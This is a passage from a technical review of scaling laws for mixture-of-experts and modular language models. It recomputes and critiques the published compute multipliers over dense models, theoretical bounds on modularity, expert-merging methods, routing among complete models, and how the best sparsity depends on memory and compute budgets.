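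The published constants agree with the multiplier of 20 that Krajewski and colleagues report at 10^20 FLOPs. At the top of the range, they give only 28, while the reported figure is over 40. Rounding could just about explain the gap if every error were in the same direction.

Even the first figure is an extrapolation, because it depends on the loss of a dense model trained with 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, a hundred times the compute of their largest runs.

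The growth is less certain than the level. It requires the best loss to fall with compute at a higher rate than the dense models' 0.0632. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the routed law three times, and the answer changes each time:

| Routed fit | Rate | Change in the multiplier from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion rate 64, without the best fifth of the runs | 0.0628 | × 0.93 |
| Expansion rate 64, all runs | 0.0645 | × 1.26 |
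| Expansion rate 16, fewer and shorter runs | 0.0715 | × 4.5 |

The last column leaves out the extra gain from choosing finer experts at larger budgets. They fitted the first version to check that the law was stable, and its coefficients look almost unchanged (β moves from 0.147 to 0.140). But that small change turns a rising multiplier into a slightly falling one. Their data give much stronger support to the claim that routing saves a lot of compute at small scale than to the claim that it saves more at large scale.

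### The reply to the 2022 cutoff

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the cutoff in Clark and colleagues' law to the fixed number of training tokens. Near a trillion active parameters, 130 billion tokens leave both dense and routed models severely undertrained. Krajewski and colleagues argue that this hurts routed models more because they need longer training to become competitive.

The conference version of the paper supports this with a calculation. Krajewski and colleagues set the routed and dense laws equal at a fixed number of tokens and solve for the model size where they cross. That size is 251 billion parameters for 10 billion tokens, 1.9 trillion for 130 billion tokens and 10 trillion for a trillion tokens. They conclude that dense models do overtake routed ones at a fixed token count, but that the crossing moves to larger models as tokens are added, and that developers who scale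 tokens along with the model never reach it.

The equation they solve does not support this reading. It uses the same N for both models, and N in the routed law counts total parameters, so it compares a routed model with a dense one that does 43 times as much arithmetic per token. The crossing is also in the wrong direction, because at 130 billion tokens the dense model has the lower loss below 1.9 trillion parameters and the routed model has the lower loss above that. If the two models have equal active parameters, as in Clark and colleagues' comparisons, the published constants give the routed model the lower loss at every size. The law therefore contradicts the cutoff and does not explain it.

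The models in Clark and colleagues' sweep were not short of data either. The largest was trained on 100 tokens per active parameter, five times the usual rule of 20, and extra experts already helped it less than they helped smaller models.

The fixed token count can still produce the decline in another way. When D is fixed, b/D^β is a constant that effectively raises the floor. At 130 billion tokens, the floor and the token term add up to 1.19 in the routed law and 1.51 in the dense one. Clark and colleagues' law has no floor, so a higher floor would have made the benefit of routing seem to decline faster even if the compute multiplier had been constant.

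A floor between 1.2 and 1.5 would flatten the slope in experts by roughly 25 to 40 percent between the smallest and largest models in their sweep. The slope for their best router flattened by 46 percent. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different text and tokenizers, but it suggests that the fixed token count accounts for much of the decline, though perhaps not all of it.

### A formula for the multiplier

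Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, modelled the multiplier, which they call efficiency leverage. They trained over 300 models at Ant Group, with up to 28 billion total parameters. They first found the best learning rate and batch size for each compute budget, whereas Krajewski and colleagues had used one learning rate throughout. They also trained each model on more than three times the optimal number of tokens, as estimated from their own fits, because developers usually overtrain.

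To isolate the activation ratio, they ran two routed experts and one shared expert (an expert that processes every token) and varied the pool of routed experts from 2 to 256. Enlarging the pool adds parameters without changing the arithmetic per token. At every budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, the loss fell with each cut in the activation ratio, down to the lowest they tried, 0.8 percent (2 experts in 256). The multiplier also rose with the budget at each fixed ratio.

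They combined these results with a third set of runs on expert size into one formula:

m = Â^(a + d·log C + γ·(log G)² + β·log G)

C is the training compute and G is the granularity, defined here as twice the model's vector width divided by the expert's inner width. The best value of about 12 would therefore be 24 on the scale that Krajewski and colleagues use. Â is the activation ratio A with an adjustment borrowed from Clark and colleagues' law, and with the fitted constants it equals A + 0.0163. The other constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117.

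Since Â is below 1, a more negative exponent means a larger multiplier, and because d is negative, the multiplier grows with compute. Tian and colleagues don't state the bases of their logarithms, but base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity reproduce their predicted multiplier of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOPs and put the best granularity near 11.

For an activation ratio of 3.1 percent, a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10^22 FLOPs:

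Â = 0.0313 + 0.0163 = 0.0476

exponent = 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 + 0.0167 × 3.585² − 0.117 × 3.585 = −0.649

m = 0.0476^(−0.649) = 7.2

The same calculation for other ratios and budgets, with granularity still at 12, gives:

| Activation ratio | 10^20 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs | 10^25 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 3.1% | 4.5 | 7.2 | 14.5 |
| 0.8% | 6.4 | 11 | 26 |
| Approaching 0 | 7.7 | 14.5 | 37 |

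Only the first column lies within the range of the data. The largest runs used 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, so the second column is a modest extrapolation and the third extends the trend by a factor of more than 10,000. The third row also assumes that the two gains combine as the formula predicts. Tian and colleagues varied one feature at a time, so their runs at a ratio of 0.8 percent all used large experts and their runs with small experts all had a ratio of 3.1 percent. However, they fitted the formula without any of the measured multipliers above 6, and it predicted those well.

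At a ratio of 3.1 percent, the multiplier grows by 26 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, or as C^0.10. This exponent is five times the 0.02 implied by the full fit of Krajewski and colleagues, but the multiplier starts much lower. The last row is an upper limit. Because Â can't fall below 0.0163, adding idle experts without limit would gain only about 30 percent over a ratio of 0.8 percent at 10^22 FLOPs, while the memory needed would keep growing.

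Tian and colleagues also attribute the disagreement with Clark and colleagues to the fixed token count, and they have better evidence for it. They calculated the best split of a compute budget between model size and training tokens for dense models and for routed models with 4 of 64 experts active. At 10^20 FLOPs, the best routed model does about 35 percent less arithmetic per token than the best dense model and trains on 54 percent more tokens. At 10^22 FLOPs, it trains on 79 percent more. Training both classes on the same number of tokens therefore leaves routed models further from their best design, and the gap widens with compute. However, their fit puts the optimum near 100 billion tokens for a routed run the size of Clark and colleagues' largest, which used 130 billion. The argument is stronger for the extrapolated cutoff than for the models Clark and colleagues trained.

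### One routed model against one dense model

Tian and colleagues tested their formula on two models much larger than those in their sweep. The routed model, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.855 billion are active, and routes each token to 12 of 384 experts plus a shared one. The dense model has 6.1 billion parameters, 7.1 times as many as the routed model uses per token. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model needed about 7 times the compute, or roughly 3.7 × 10^22 FLOPs against 5 × 10^21.

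The dense model's loss fell faster early on, but by the last 100 billion tokens the two models' losses were within about 0.01 of each other. Under the dense scaling law of Krajewski and colleagues, a loss difference of 0.01 at this size corresponds to a difference of about 8 percent in parameters, so the multiplier is about 7 whichever model was ahead. The formula predicts just under 7 at the routed model's budget.

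This is also the best evidence that the multiplier grows. According to the formula, the same design had a multiplier of about 5.4 at the top of the sweep, 6 × 10^20 FLOPs. If the multiplier had stayed at 5.4, the routed model should have finished about 0.03 behind, a gap large enough to see. But this is only one pair of models, trained with less than ten times the sweep's largest budget, so it can't distinguish steady growth from growth that soon levels off.

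The comparison also holds the number of training tokens fixed, a practice Tian and colleagues criticise. This probably matters little here, because both models were trained on several times more tokens than is optimal under the fitted scaling laws. According to the dense scaling law of Krajewski and colleagues, a dense model with the best mix of size and tokens would have reached the same loss with only about 6 percent less compute.

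### Larger runs

In *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters*, Krajewski, Chochowski and Korzekwa (2025) trained routed models with 11 billion and 56 billion total parameters. The largest run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs, about 1,500 times as many as any run used to fit the 2024 law. They compared standard designs, which pick one or two of 8 large experts, with fine-grained versions that pick 8 or 16 of 64 experts an eighth of the size. Each fine-grained model had the same number of total and active parameters as its standard counterpart.

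The table gives the final loss of the 56-billion-parameter models after 300 billion tokens. For the 11-billion-parameter models, it gives the share of training steps each design saved in reaching the first design's final loss, for three lengths of training.

| Design | Steps saved, 25 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Active parameters (56-billion model) | Loss (56-billion model) |
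|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 experts | – | – | – | 10.7 billion | 1.811 |
| 8 of 64 | 21.6% | 27.9% | 33.6% | 10.7 billion | 1.779 |
| 2 of 8 | 34.5% | 32.8% | 32.8% | 17.1 billion | 1.780 |
| 16 of 64 | 24.6% | 32.8% | 39.4% | 17.1 billion | 1.757 |

At the larger size, the fine-grained model with 10.7 billion active parameters matched the standard one with 17.1 billion, using 37 percent less arithmetic per token. Small experts therefore still help at a realistic scale, but less than the 2024 law suggests. The law predicts that going from granularity 1 to 8 in a model this size cuts the loss by about 0.085, but the measured cuts were 0.032 and 0.023. Different text and a much lower expansion rate (8 instead of 64) may explain the difference.

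The fine-grained design that picks 16 experts was clearly worse than its standard counterpart after 25 billion tokens, level with it after 50 billion and better after 100 billion. A study that trained every model on only 25 billion tokens would have reached the opposite conclusion about expert size. Part of the growth in step savings is mechanical, because a constant gain in loss equals more training steps as the loss curve flattens, but this effect can't explain why the ranking reversed.

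These runs had no dense baseline, so they show that one kind of routed model beats another but do not test the multiplier over dense models.

The largest models built on Tian and colleagues' formula are those of the Ling 2.0 series, from the same team. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the team's technical report, describes three models with 16 billion, 103 billion and one trillion total parameters. Each picks 8 of 256 experts plus one shared expert per token, and each trained on more than 20 trillion tokens. The team says that the series confirms a multiplier of about 7:

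| Model | Active parameters | Dense models it matches, according to the team | Ratio | Multiplier from the formula at its training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 1.4 billion | Below 10 billion | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 6.1 billion | Below 40 billion | 6.6 | 11 |
| Ling-1T | 51 billion | – | – | 14 |

The ratios are weak evidence for the size of the multiplier. They are based on benchmark scores against dense models, not on the loss of a dense model trained on the same text, so much of the difference could be due to data or later fine-tuning. They also give no evidence that the multiplier grows with training compute. Under the formula, a model trained at these budgets should match a dense model with 9 to 11 times its active parameters, and the multiplier should be higher for the larger model, but the reported ratio is about 7 for both.

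The team also checked the routed curve alone. To test a design change with little compute, they train five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using the fitted laws to set each model's size, token count and other settings. They report that this method predicts final training losses to within 0.01, and they used it to choose features for the trillion-parameter model, at 100 times the compute. This suggests that routed models follow a smooth law over a wide range. But the multiplier also depends on the dense curve, and the largest dense model that any of these studies trained alongside a routed one is the 6.1-billion-parameter partner of Ling-mini-beta.

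## The case that modular structure changes the slope of the law

The exponents that Krajewski and colleagues fitted for routed and dense models differ by only 2 percent. Separate theoretical work predicts a much larger difference for networks whose modules match the parts of a task.

Suppose a smooth function of one variable can be learned from ten examples spread along its range. An arbitrary function of ten variables needs ten values of each variable in every combination, which is 10^10 examples. But if the function is a sum of ten one-variable functions, and the learner is built to use that structure, the task reduces to ten one-variable problems and needs about 100 examples. The number of independent directions in which the inputs vary is called the intrinsic dimension of the task. The theory holds that the number of examples a modular network needs does not grow exponentially with the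 intrinsic dimension.

### One module for each part

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, turned this intuition into formulas. They treat a network as a linear function of its parameters: the features it computes from an input are random and fixed, and training only chooses how to weight them. The correct answer is a weighted sum of infinitely many such features, of which the model has p. With one output and more examples n than parameters, their expected test error simplifies to

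error = c · (p + 1)^(−1/Ω^v) · (n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

Here c is the error of a model that always outputs zero, v is the intrinsic dimension and Ω is a constant above 1. The middle factor is the error due to missing parameters. The last factor is the penalty for limited data, which approaches 1 as n grows. A larger v shrinks the exponent on p, so adding parameters helps less. Boopathy and colleagues assumed this dependence on v by choosing the target's weights so that its effective number of free parameters grows as Ω^(2v), in line with earlier work on regression in many dimensions.

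In the modular version, each module receives only a projection of the input onto u dimensions, and the network adds up the modules' outputs. The correct answer has the same form. The exponent then becomes 1/Ω^u, which does not depend on the size of the whole task. For dense networks on a test problem, Boopathy and colleagues fitted Ω = 1.57. Putting that value into both formulas gives:

| Network | Exponent on parameters | Factor by which parameters must grow to halve the error |
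|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 input dimensions | 0.41 | 6 |
| Dense, 5 input dimensions | 0.10 | 740 |
| Dense, 9 input dimensions | 0.017 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Modular, one dimension per module | 0.64 | 3 |

The formula requires more examples than parameters, so the amount of data needed grows just as fast. Boopathy and colleagues describe the growth for dense networks as exponential in v, but their formula, taken literally, grows faster than that.

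They also conclude that the number of examples a modular network needs does not depend on v, which is slightly too strong. Their proof assumes that the model has more parameters than the v × u numbers that specify one module's projection. The number of parameters, and therefore of examples, must grow at least in proportion to v, which is still far better than the dense case.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the dense network in the theory cannot adapt its features to the task. Real dense networks change their features during training and may learn some of the structure. Unlike a routed network, the modular network runs all of its modules on every input, so the theory predicts savings in data but does not cover arithmetic per example.

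### Finding the right modules

In the experiments, this advantage was hard to get by ordinary training. On one task, the correct answer was a sum of sine functions, each depending on a single direction in the input. Boopathy and colleagues searched for the smallest training set that brought the test error to a fixed level, for inputs of two to nine dimensions. A modular network started from random parameters needed more examples than a dense one.

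They reasoned that the wrong projections make the training data harder to fit, so they then added a step before training to search for projections that let small weights fit the data. Starting from these projections, the modular network needed the fewest examples of the three. The number it needed still grew with the input dimension, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising modular networks.

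Two other tasks indicate the size of the gain. The first is a variant of the sine-wave task in which each module depends on the input's distance from a point. In the second, the network sees six small photographs at once and must assign each to one of ten classes. The test inputs use combinations of classes that never occur in the million training inputs.

| Network | Error on the sine-wave variant | Accuracy on six photographs |
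|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.30 | 42.6% |
| Modular, random start | 0.56 | 45.3% |
| Modular, projections found first | 0.39 | 49.9% |

In the photograph task, all the modules shared weights because the task repeats one problem six times. This design builds part of the solution into the network. The gain of 7 percentage points is modest, and because it was measured on a fixed training set, it doesn't give a scaling exponent. None of these experiments involved language, where nobody can specify the parts in advance.

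### A bound in which extra experts barely count

The opposite conclusion comes from Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, who analysed transformers with a router that picks k of E experts for each token. He assumes that the inputs have intrinsic dimension v and that the correct answer is a smooth function of them, with a number h measuring the smoothness. He then bounds the squared error after training on n examples. Leaving out constants and slowly varying factors, the bound is

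error ≲ N_act^(−2h/v) + N_act/n + T·ℓ·k·ln(eE/k)/n

N_act is the number of active parameters, T is the number of layers, ℓ is the number of tokens in a sequence, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The first term is the approximation error, which would remain even with the best possible parameters. The second is the estimation error, which comes from fitting N_act parameters to a finite number of examples. The third, the routing error, is the only one specific to a mixture of experts.

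The logarithm comes from counting the ways the router can choose experts. There are at most (eE/k)^k ways to choose k experts out of E, and the router makes this choice for every token in every layer. The data needed to single out one option grows with the logarithm of the number of options, much like the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one item in a list. With 8 active experts, ln(eE/k) is 3.1 for a pool of 64 and 5.9 for a pool of 1,024, so having sixteen times as many experts less than doubles the routing term.

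If training compute is proportional to n × N_act, the best split between the two gives an error that falls as compute to the power −h/(h + v). A dense transformer has the same exponent under the same assumptions. Because the exponents are equal, the compute multiplier would stay constant, and adding experts could change only the constants.

This result is only an upper bound on the error, though, and the error itself can behave differently. For a fixed k, the bound is lowest when E = k, which means no routing. Zoubeirou a Mayaki found in his experiments that this is a poor choice. On small language models, the loss rose with the routing term as long as the pool was at most eight times the number of active experts. With larger pools, it fell again. With 4 active experts, for example, going from 16 to 64 experts cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. He attributes the gain to specialization, which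 the bound does not capture.

The proof also has a gap at the step that produces the logarithm. It groups all possible models by how they assign experts to layers and token positions, then uses the same assignment for every input. A real router sends different inputs to different experts, so training has to fit all E of them. A standard count of the fitted parameters would put total rather than active parameters into the estimation term, which would then grow roughly in proportion to E. The proof therefore does not establish that the term grows only logarithmically with E when routing depends on the input.

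Exponents fitted to real models don't follow the theory closely either. Zoubeirou a Mayaki compared it with those that Ludziejewski and colleagues published in 2025 for models with 1 to 32 experts, where one expert means a dense model:

| Experts | Exponent on active parameters | Exponent on tokens | Token exponent predicted by the theory | Exponent on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.154 | 0.0944 |
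| 8 | 0.168 | 0.234 | 0.144 | 0.0976 |
| 32 | 0.156 | 0.265 | 0.135 | 0.0981 |

The fitted token exponent rises by a third as experts are added, whereas the theory predicts a slight fall. Most of that improvement disappears in the compute exponent because the exponent on active parameters gets worse. The compute exponent for 32 experts is only 4 percent above the dense one, which would raise the multiplier by a factor of about 1.6 over a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute. These fits support a small change in slope, much smaller than the one in the theory of matched modules.

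### Splitting by region or by variable

Although the two theories reach different conclusions, in both the exponent depends on the dimension of the function that a module has to learn. Boopathy and colleagues assume that each part of the task depends on only u directions and that each module receives only those. Zoubeirou a Mayaki allows any smooth function of all v dimensions, and his experts receive the token's whole vector. If the target were a sum of u-dimensional pieces and the network had one matching module for each, his approximation term would have the exponent 2h/u instead of 2h/v.

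A router in a mixture of experts divides the inputs into regions and sends each region to a few experts. Each expert then has a smaller region to fit, but the dimension of the inputs stays the same, since a small region of a nine-dimensional space still has nine dimensions. A fixed number of regions should therefore improve the constant in the scaling law but not change the exponent.

The number of regions could also grow with the budget. One of Zoubeirou a Mayaki's constructions assigns one expert to each region, and its approximation error falls as E^(−2h/v). This beats a single large expert only when the experts roughly outnumber the active parameters, but real models have hundreds of experts per layer and billions of active parameters.

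Modularity can change the slope only if much of the difficulty of predicting text comes from parts that each depend on few variables, and only if training finds those parts. Boopathy and colleagues expect routing to help to the extent that it lets modules work on low-dimensional inputs, but they do not prove a result for routed networks.

### Models trained in separate parts

Some systems are more modular than a mixture of experts that chooses experts separately for each token. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) used complete language models as experts, each trained on one kind of text, such as court opinions or computer science papers. They first trained one model on mixed text, then copied it and continued training each copy on its own domain, with no communication between copies. To predict the next token, they averaged the experts' predictions, giving more weight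 to experts that had predicted the preceding text well.

With eight domains, they compared the experts with a dense transformer the size of one expert, trained for the same total number of updates. They also repeated the procedure on eight random splits of the text. The table gives perplexity averaged over the eight training domains and eight unseen ones.

| Size of one expert | Dense transformer | Experts on separate domains | Experts on random splits |
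|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.5 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| 350 million | 18.5 | 16.7 | 21.5 |
| 750 million | 17.0 | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 16.3 | 14.6 | 18.9 |

The random splits did worse than the dense model at every size, although they had as many parameters as the domain experts. The modules therefore had to match some division in the data, since extra parameters alone were not enough. This agrees qualitatively with the theory of matched modules.

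The domain experts cut perplexity by 10 to 12 percent at every size, with no clear trend. Expressed as a multiplier on GPU time, the gain rises between the two smallest sizes, because the dense curve flattens with size. Each step up in size doubled the GPU time, so interpolating between the dense models suggests that a dense model would need roughly 1.6 times the GPU time to match the smallest set of experts and 2.7 times to match the next. The two larger sets beat every dense model in the comparison, so their multipliers are unknown, and two points are too few to estimate a slope.

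The comparison matches the models on training compute, but running all eight experts at inference takes eight times the arithmetic of the dense model. Averaging the experts' parameters into a single model removes the extra arithmetic and keeps much of the gain. On the training domains, the largest averaged model had a perplexity of 13.4, against 13.0 for the full set of experts and 14.2 for the dense transformer.

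Li and colleagues extended the method to 64 domains with experts of 350 million parameters each, 22.4 billion in total. After 2,565 GPU hours of training, the experts together performed about as well as a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters trained for 6,144 GPU hours. Part of the difference comes from training the experts separately, which requires less communication between chips and allowed up to 33 percent more updates per second. The figures therefore compare GPU time, not FLOPs. Li and colleagues call this a preliminary scaling study and do not fit a scaling law to the results.

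Its successor, *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023), replaces the hand-made domains with clusters that an algorithm finds in the text, and runs only some of the experts for each prediction. It varied both the number of clusters and the training compute, with a single cluster as the dense baseline. More than one cluster always gave a lower perplexity than the dense model, and the best number of clusters grew with compute. This is what one would expect if the multiplier rose with training compute, but the paper doesn't give an exponent, so it can't show whether the multiplier keeps rising.

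*Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) applies the approach to languages instead of topics, and reports further gains from training in rounds that follow language families. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) trains the experts separately, then combines them into one ordinary mixture-of-experts model. It uses their feed-forward layers as the model's experts, averages the remaining layers and fine-tunes the whole.

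DiPaCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, also sends a whole document along one path, but the paths share modules. Workers train the paths mostly separately and synchronise the shared modules only occasionally. A DiPaCo model with 256 possible paths of 150 million parameters each outperformed a dense transformer of about a billion parameters after the same number of training steps and in less time. Because many paths train in parallel, equal steps don't mean equal compute, so the result does not give a compute multiplier.

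FlexOlmo, which Ai2 released in 2025, instead lets data owners each train an expert on their own text without sharing it. The experts then join a common MoE model that can run with or without any of them. This approach scales the number of data sources. Its comparisons with models trained on less data or on pooled data test whether this arrangement works, not how the loss falls as training compute grows. Neither project published a fitted scaling law.

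### Choosing among complete models

The most modular arrangement leaves trained models unchanged and trains only a router that sends each question to one of them. *RouterEval* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) studied how performance changes with the number of models to choose from. The researchers collected more than 200 million records of how over 8,500 language models performed on 12 benchmarks, which let them simulate any router without running the models again.

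Their ideal router always picks a model that answers correctly, if the pool has one. They made weaker versions that pick this way with some probability and at random otherwise. For each pool size, they drew 100 random pools and averaged the scores. When the router picked ideally at least half the time, performance rose quickly with the number of candidates, mostly between 2 and 10 candidates. Some pools of weak models outperformed a strong reference model such as GPT-4.

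The ideal router makes this look better than it is. In one pool of ten models, none scored above 30 percent on MMLU, a knowledge test with four answers per question, yet the ideal router reached 95 percent. If ten models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75^10, or 94 percent, of the questions. The router's score is therefore weak evidence that the models had complementary skills.

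Trained routers did far worse. On MMLU, the ideal router's score rose from 0.89 with three candidates to 0.92 with five, while the best trained router's fell from 0.74 to 0.70. The pools of five were not made by adding two models to the pools of three, so the fall may not be due to the extra candidates. But the best trained router was only 2 to 4 percent better than the best single model in its pool, and on several other benchmarks no trained router beat the best single model.

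Huang and colleagues compare the rise to Kaplan's law because they view more candidates as more parameters that are mostly idle. They don't fit a formula, and they plot benchmark accuracy against the number of models, regardless of how much compute each one took to train. Without a training budget, there is no compute exponent to compare with the dense one.

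## The case that the scarce resource decides which model is better

A compute multiplier counts only training FLOPs, but some developers have enough compute and lack the memory to store a large model or the text to train it. Several research groups argue that whether a dense or routed model is better depends on which resource is scarce. Routed models easily outperform dense ones when total parameters are unlimited, but when they are limited, the better model depends on how much compute and text the developer has for a model of that size.

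### One law for both classes

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained over 280 models with 1 (dense) to 32 experts for *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*. The largest had 2.7 billion active or 5 billion total parameters. Each token went to one expert, every expert was as large as the dense layer it replaced, and the learning rate depended on the number of experts.

They started from the Chinchilla law and let everything except the floor depend on the number of experts:

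L = a·Ê^δ·N_act^(α + γ·ln Ê) + b·Ê^ω·D^(β + ζ·ln Ê) + c

N_act is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Ê is the bounded expert count from Clark and colleagues' law. For any fixed number of experts, the formula reduces to an ordinary Chinchilla law. The two extremes are:

1 expert (dense): L = 30.4/N_act^0.182 + 54.0/D^0.197 + 1.36

32 experts: L = 16.5/N_act^0.156 + 234.7/D^0.265 + 1.36

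The joint formula's typical error was 0.006 on the runs used to fit it and 0.004 on 30 held-out runs with the lowest losses. Separate Chinchilla laws for each number of experts fit only slightly better, which suggests that the joint formula captures the effect of adding experts.

With 32 experts, the size term in the mixture-of-experts formula is lower than in the dense formula up to about 14 billion active parameters and higher beyond that. The token term is higher up to about 2 billion tokens and lower beyond that. The law therefore allows for both trends that earlier studies reported: the benefit of routing shrinks as models grow at a fixed number of tokens, and it grows with the number of tokens at a fixed model size.

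It does not reproduce the cutoff, however. At 130 billion tokens, the number Clark and colleagues used, the token term gives 32 experts an advantage of 0.09. The size term never gives them a disadvantage of more than 0.025, so they have the lower loss at every number of active parameters.

### When only compute is scarce

For a fixed training budget, the best routed model has fewer active parameters than the best dense model and trains on more text. The first four columns below come from Ludziejewski and colleagues. The total parameters and losses follow from their formulas.

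| Training FLOPs | Experts | Active parameters | Tokens | Total parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 2.59 |
| 10^20 | 8 | 990 million | 17 billion | 5 billion | 2.53 |
| 10^20 | 32 | 669 million | 24.9 billion | 12 billion | 2.47 |
| 10^22 | 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 18.8 billion | 2.16 |
| 10^22 | 8 | 14.4 billion | 115.8 billion | 82 billion | 2.11 |
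| 10^22 | 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 270 billion | 2.07 |

At 10^20 FLOPs, the 32-expert model processes 2.6 times as many tokens as the dense one and stores 7 times as many parameters. At 10^22 FLOPs it stores 14 times as many.

The law also gives the compute that routing saves. The table shows the share of a dense model's training FLOPs that a routed model saves in reaching the same loss, with both models at their best size and token count:

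| Experts | Dense model trained with 10^20 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs | 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 18% | 22% |
| 4 | 26% | 34% | 41% |
| 8 | 40% | 49% | 56% |
| 16 | 53% | 61% | 67% |
| 32 | 64% | 70% | 74% |

For 32 experts, these savings correspond to multipliers of 2.8, 3.3 and 3.9. The largest experimental runs used about 5 × 10^20 FLOPs, so only the first column is within the tested range.

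### When memory is scarce

A running model needs memory for its parameters and for a cache of intermediate results from the tokens it has already read. Ludziejewski and colleagues used their law to find the best number of experts for three common amounts of memory: one consumer graphics card (24 GB), one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip (80 GB) and a machine with eight H100s (640 GB). They assumed 16-bit numbers and a cache for 16,000 tokens.

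| Training FLOPs | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

A larger training budget lowers the best number of experts, and more memory raises it. At 10^24 FLOPs, the dense model is better on both the 24 GB card and the 80 GB chip.

By the paper's formulas, a 24 GB card has room for either a dense model with 6.9 billion parameters or a 16-expert model with 10.6 billion, of which 1.1 billion are active. The routed model can have more parameters because it is narrower, so its cache takes up less memory.

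| | Dense | 16 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss at 10^21 FLOPs | 2.35 | 2.29 |
| Predicted loss at 10^24 FLOPs | 1.99 | 2.07 |
| Size term at 10^24 FLOPs | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Token term at 10^24 FLOPs | 0.13 | 0.05 |

With the smaller budget, tokens are the bottleneck. The routed model can train on 154 billion tokens, while the best dense model, which has 5.7 billion parameters and does not fill the card's memory, trains on 29 billion. With the larger budget, both models train on so much text that more would hardly help. The remaining loss comes mostly from the size term, which is smaller for the dense model because it has six times as many active parameters.

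The exact budget at which dense models take over is uncertain. The 10^24 comparison requires training the dense model on 24 trillion tokens, about 3,500 per parameter, but the law was fitted to runs with at most about 73 tokens per active parameter. Ludziejewski and colleagues warn that the law fits worse for heavily overtrained models. A much safer conclusion is that, with unlimited training, a dense model should beat a routed one with the same total number of parameters.

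They tested the opposite case, in which the routed model should win, by training three models with 1.1 billion total parameters each. One is dense, one has 2 experts and 709 million active parameters, and one has 4 experts and 426 million. With the same compute, the three models can train on about 12, 19 and 31 billion tokens respectively. Over a range of budgets, the routed models reached a lower loss, even where the dense model had trained past its compute-optimal number of tokens. The gaps are small, though. For those three token counts, the law predicts that the routed models' losses are only 0.01 and 0.02 lower than the dense model's.

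"Joint MoE Scaling Laws" gives a rule of thumb that a routed model with E experts, for E up to 8, beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens. This can take more training compute. Attention stays dense, so a 4-expert model does 39 percent of the dense model's arithmetic per token, and training it on four times the tokens takes about 55 percent more compute.

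Routing also has an advantage when one FLOP budget has to cover both training and inference, because a model with fewer active parameters leaves more of the budget for training. In an example with 5 × 10^22 FLOPs and 100 billion tokens of inference, routed models overtake dense ones at smaller sizes than when the budget covers training alone.

### How sparse a model should be

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, studied the same trade-off at Apple by varying the share of experts that stay idle. They define sparsity as

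S = (E − K)/E

where E is the number of experts in a layer and K is the number that run for one token, so S is one minus the activation ratio. They trained models at sparsities from 0 to 98 percent with budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOPs. For each budget, they fitted a smooth surface that predicts the loss from total parameters and sparsity.

Without a cap on total parameters, more sparsity always lowered the loss. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters and fewer active ones. The gain from sparsity was about the same at every compute budget.

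Capping the total number of parameters changes which model is better. For a fixed total size and budget, loss first falls and then rises as sparsity increases. The best sparsity increases with total size and approaches 100 percent for large models. Up to about 500 million parameters, a dense model was best at most budgets.

At a fixed total size, a larger budget generally lowers the best sparsity, which agrees with the memory results of Ludziejewski and colleagues. The summary near the end of the paper gives the opposite direction, but the main analysis and the appendix both report the decrease. The scaling law that Abnar and colleagues fitted also implies it:

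L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ · N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters. The fitted exponents are α = 0.596, β = 0.395, λ = −0.167, δ = 0.160 and γ = 0.160, and the constants are a = 16,612, b = 5,456, c = 0.46, d = 17.3 and e = 0.94. Since δ and γ are almost equal, the fourth term depends roughly on (1 − S)·N, an estimate of the number of active parameters.

With N and the compute budget C fixed, the number of tokens is approximately C/(6·(1 − S)·N). Raising the sparsity lowers the second and third terms, because the model can train on more tokens and because λ is negative. It raises the fourth term, because fewer parameters are active. At the best sparsity these effects balance:

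0.395 × (second term) + 0.167 × (third term) = 0.160 × (fourth term)

A larger compute budget shrinks the second term, so the best model is denser. For a model with a billion total parameters, the best sparsity is about 87 percent at 10^20 FLOPs and 62 percent at 10^21. For one with 10 billion parameters, it is about 98 percent at 10^20 FLOPs.

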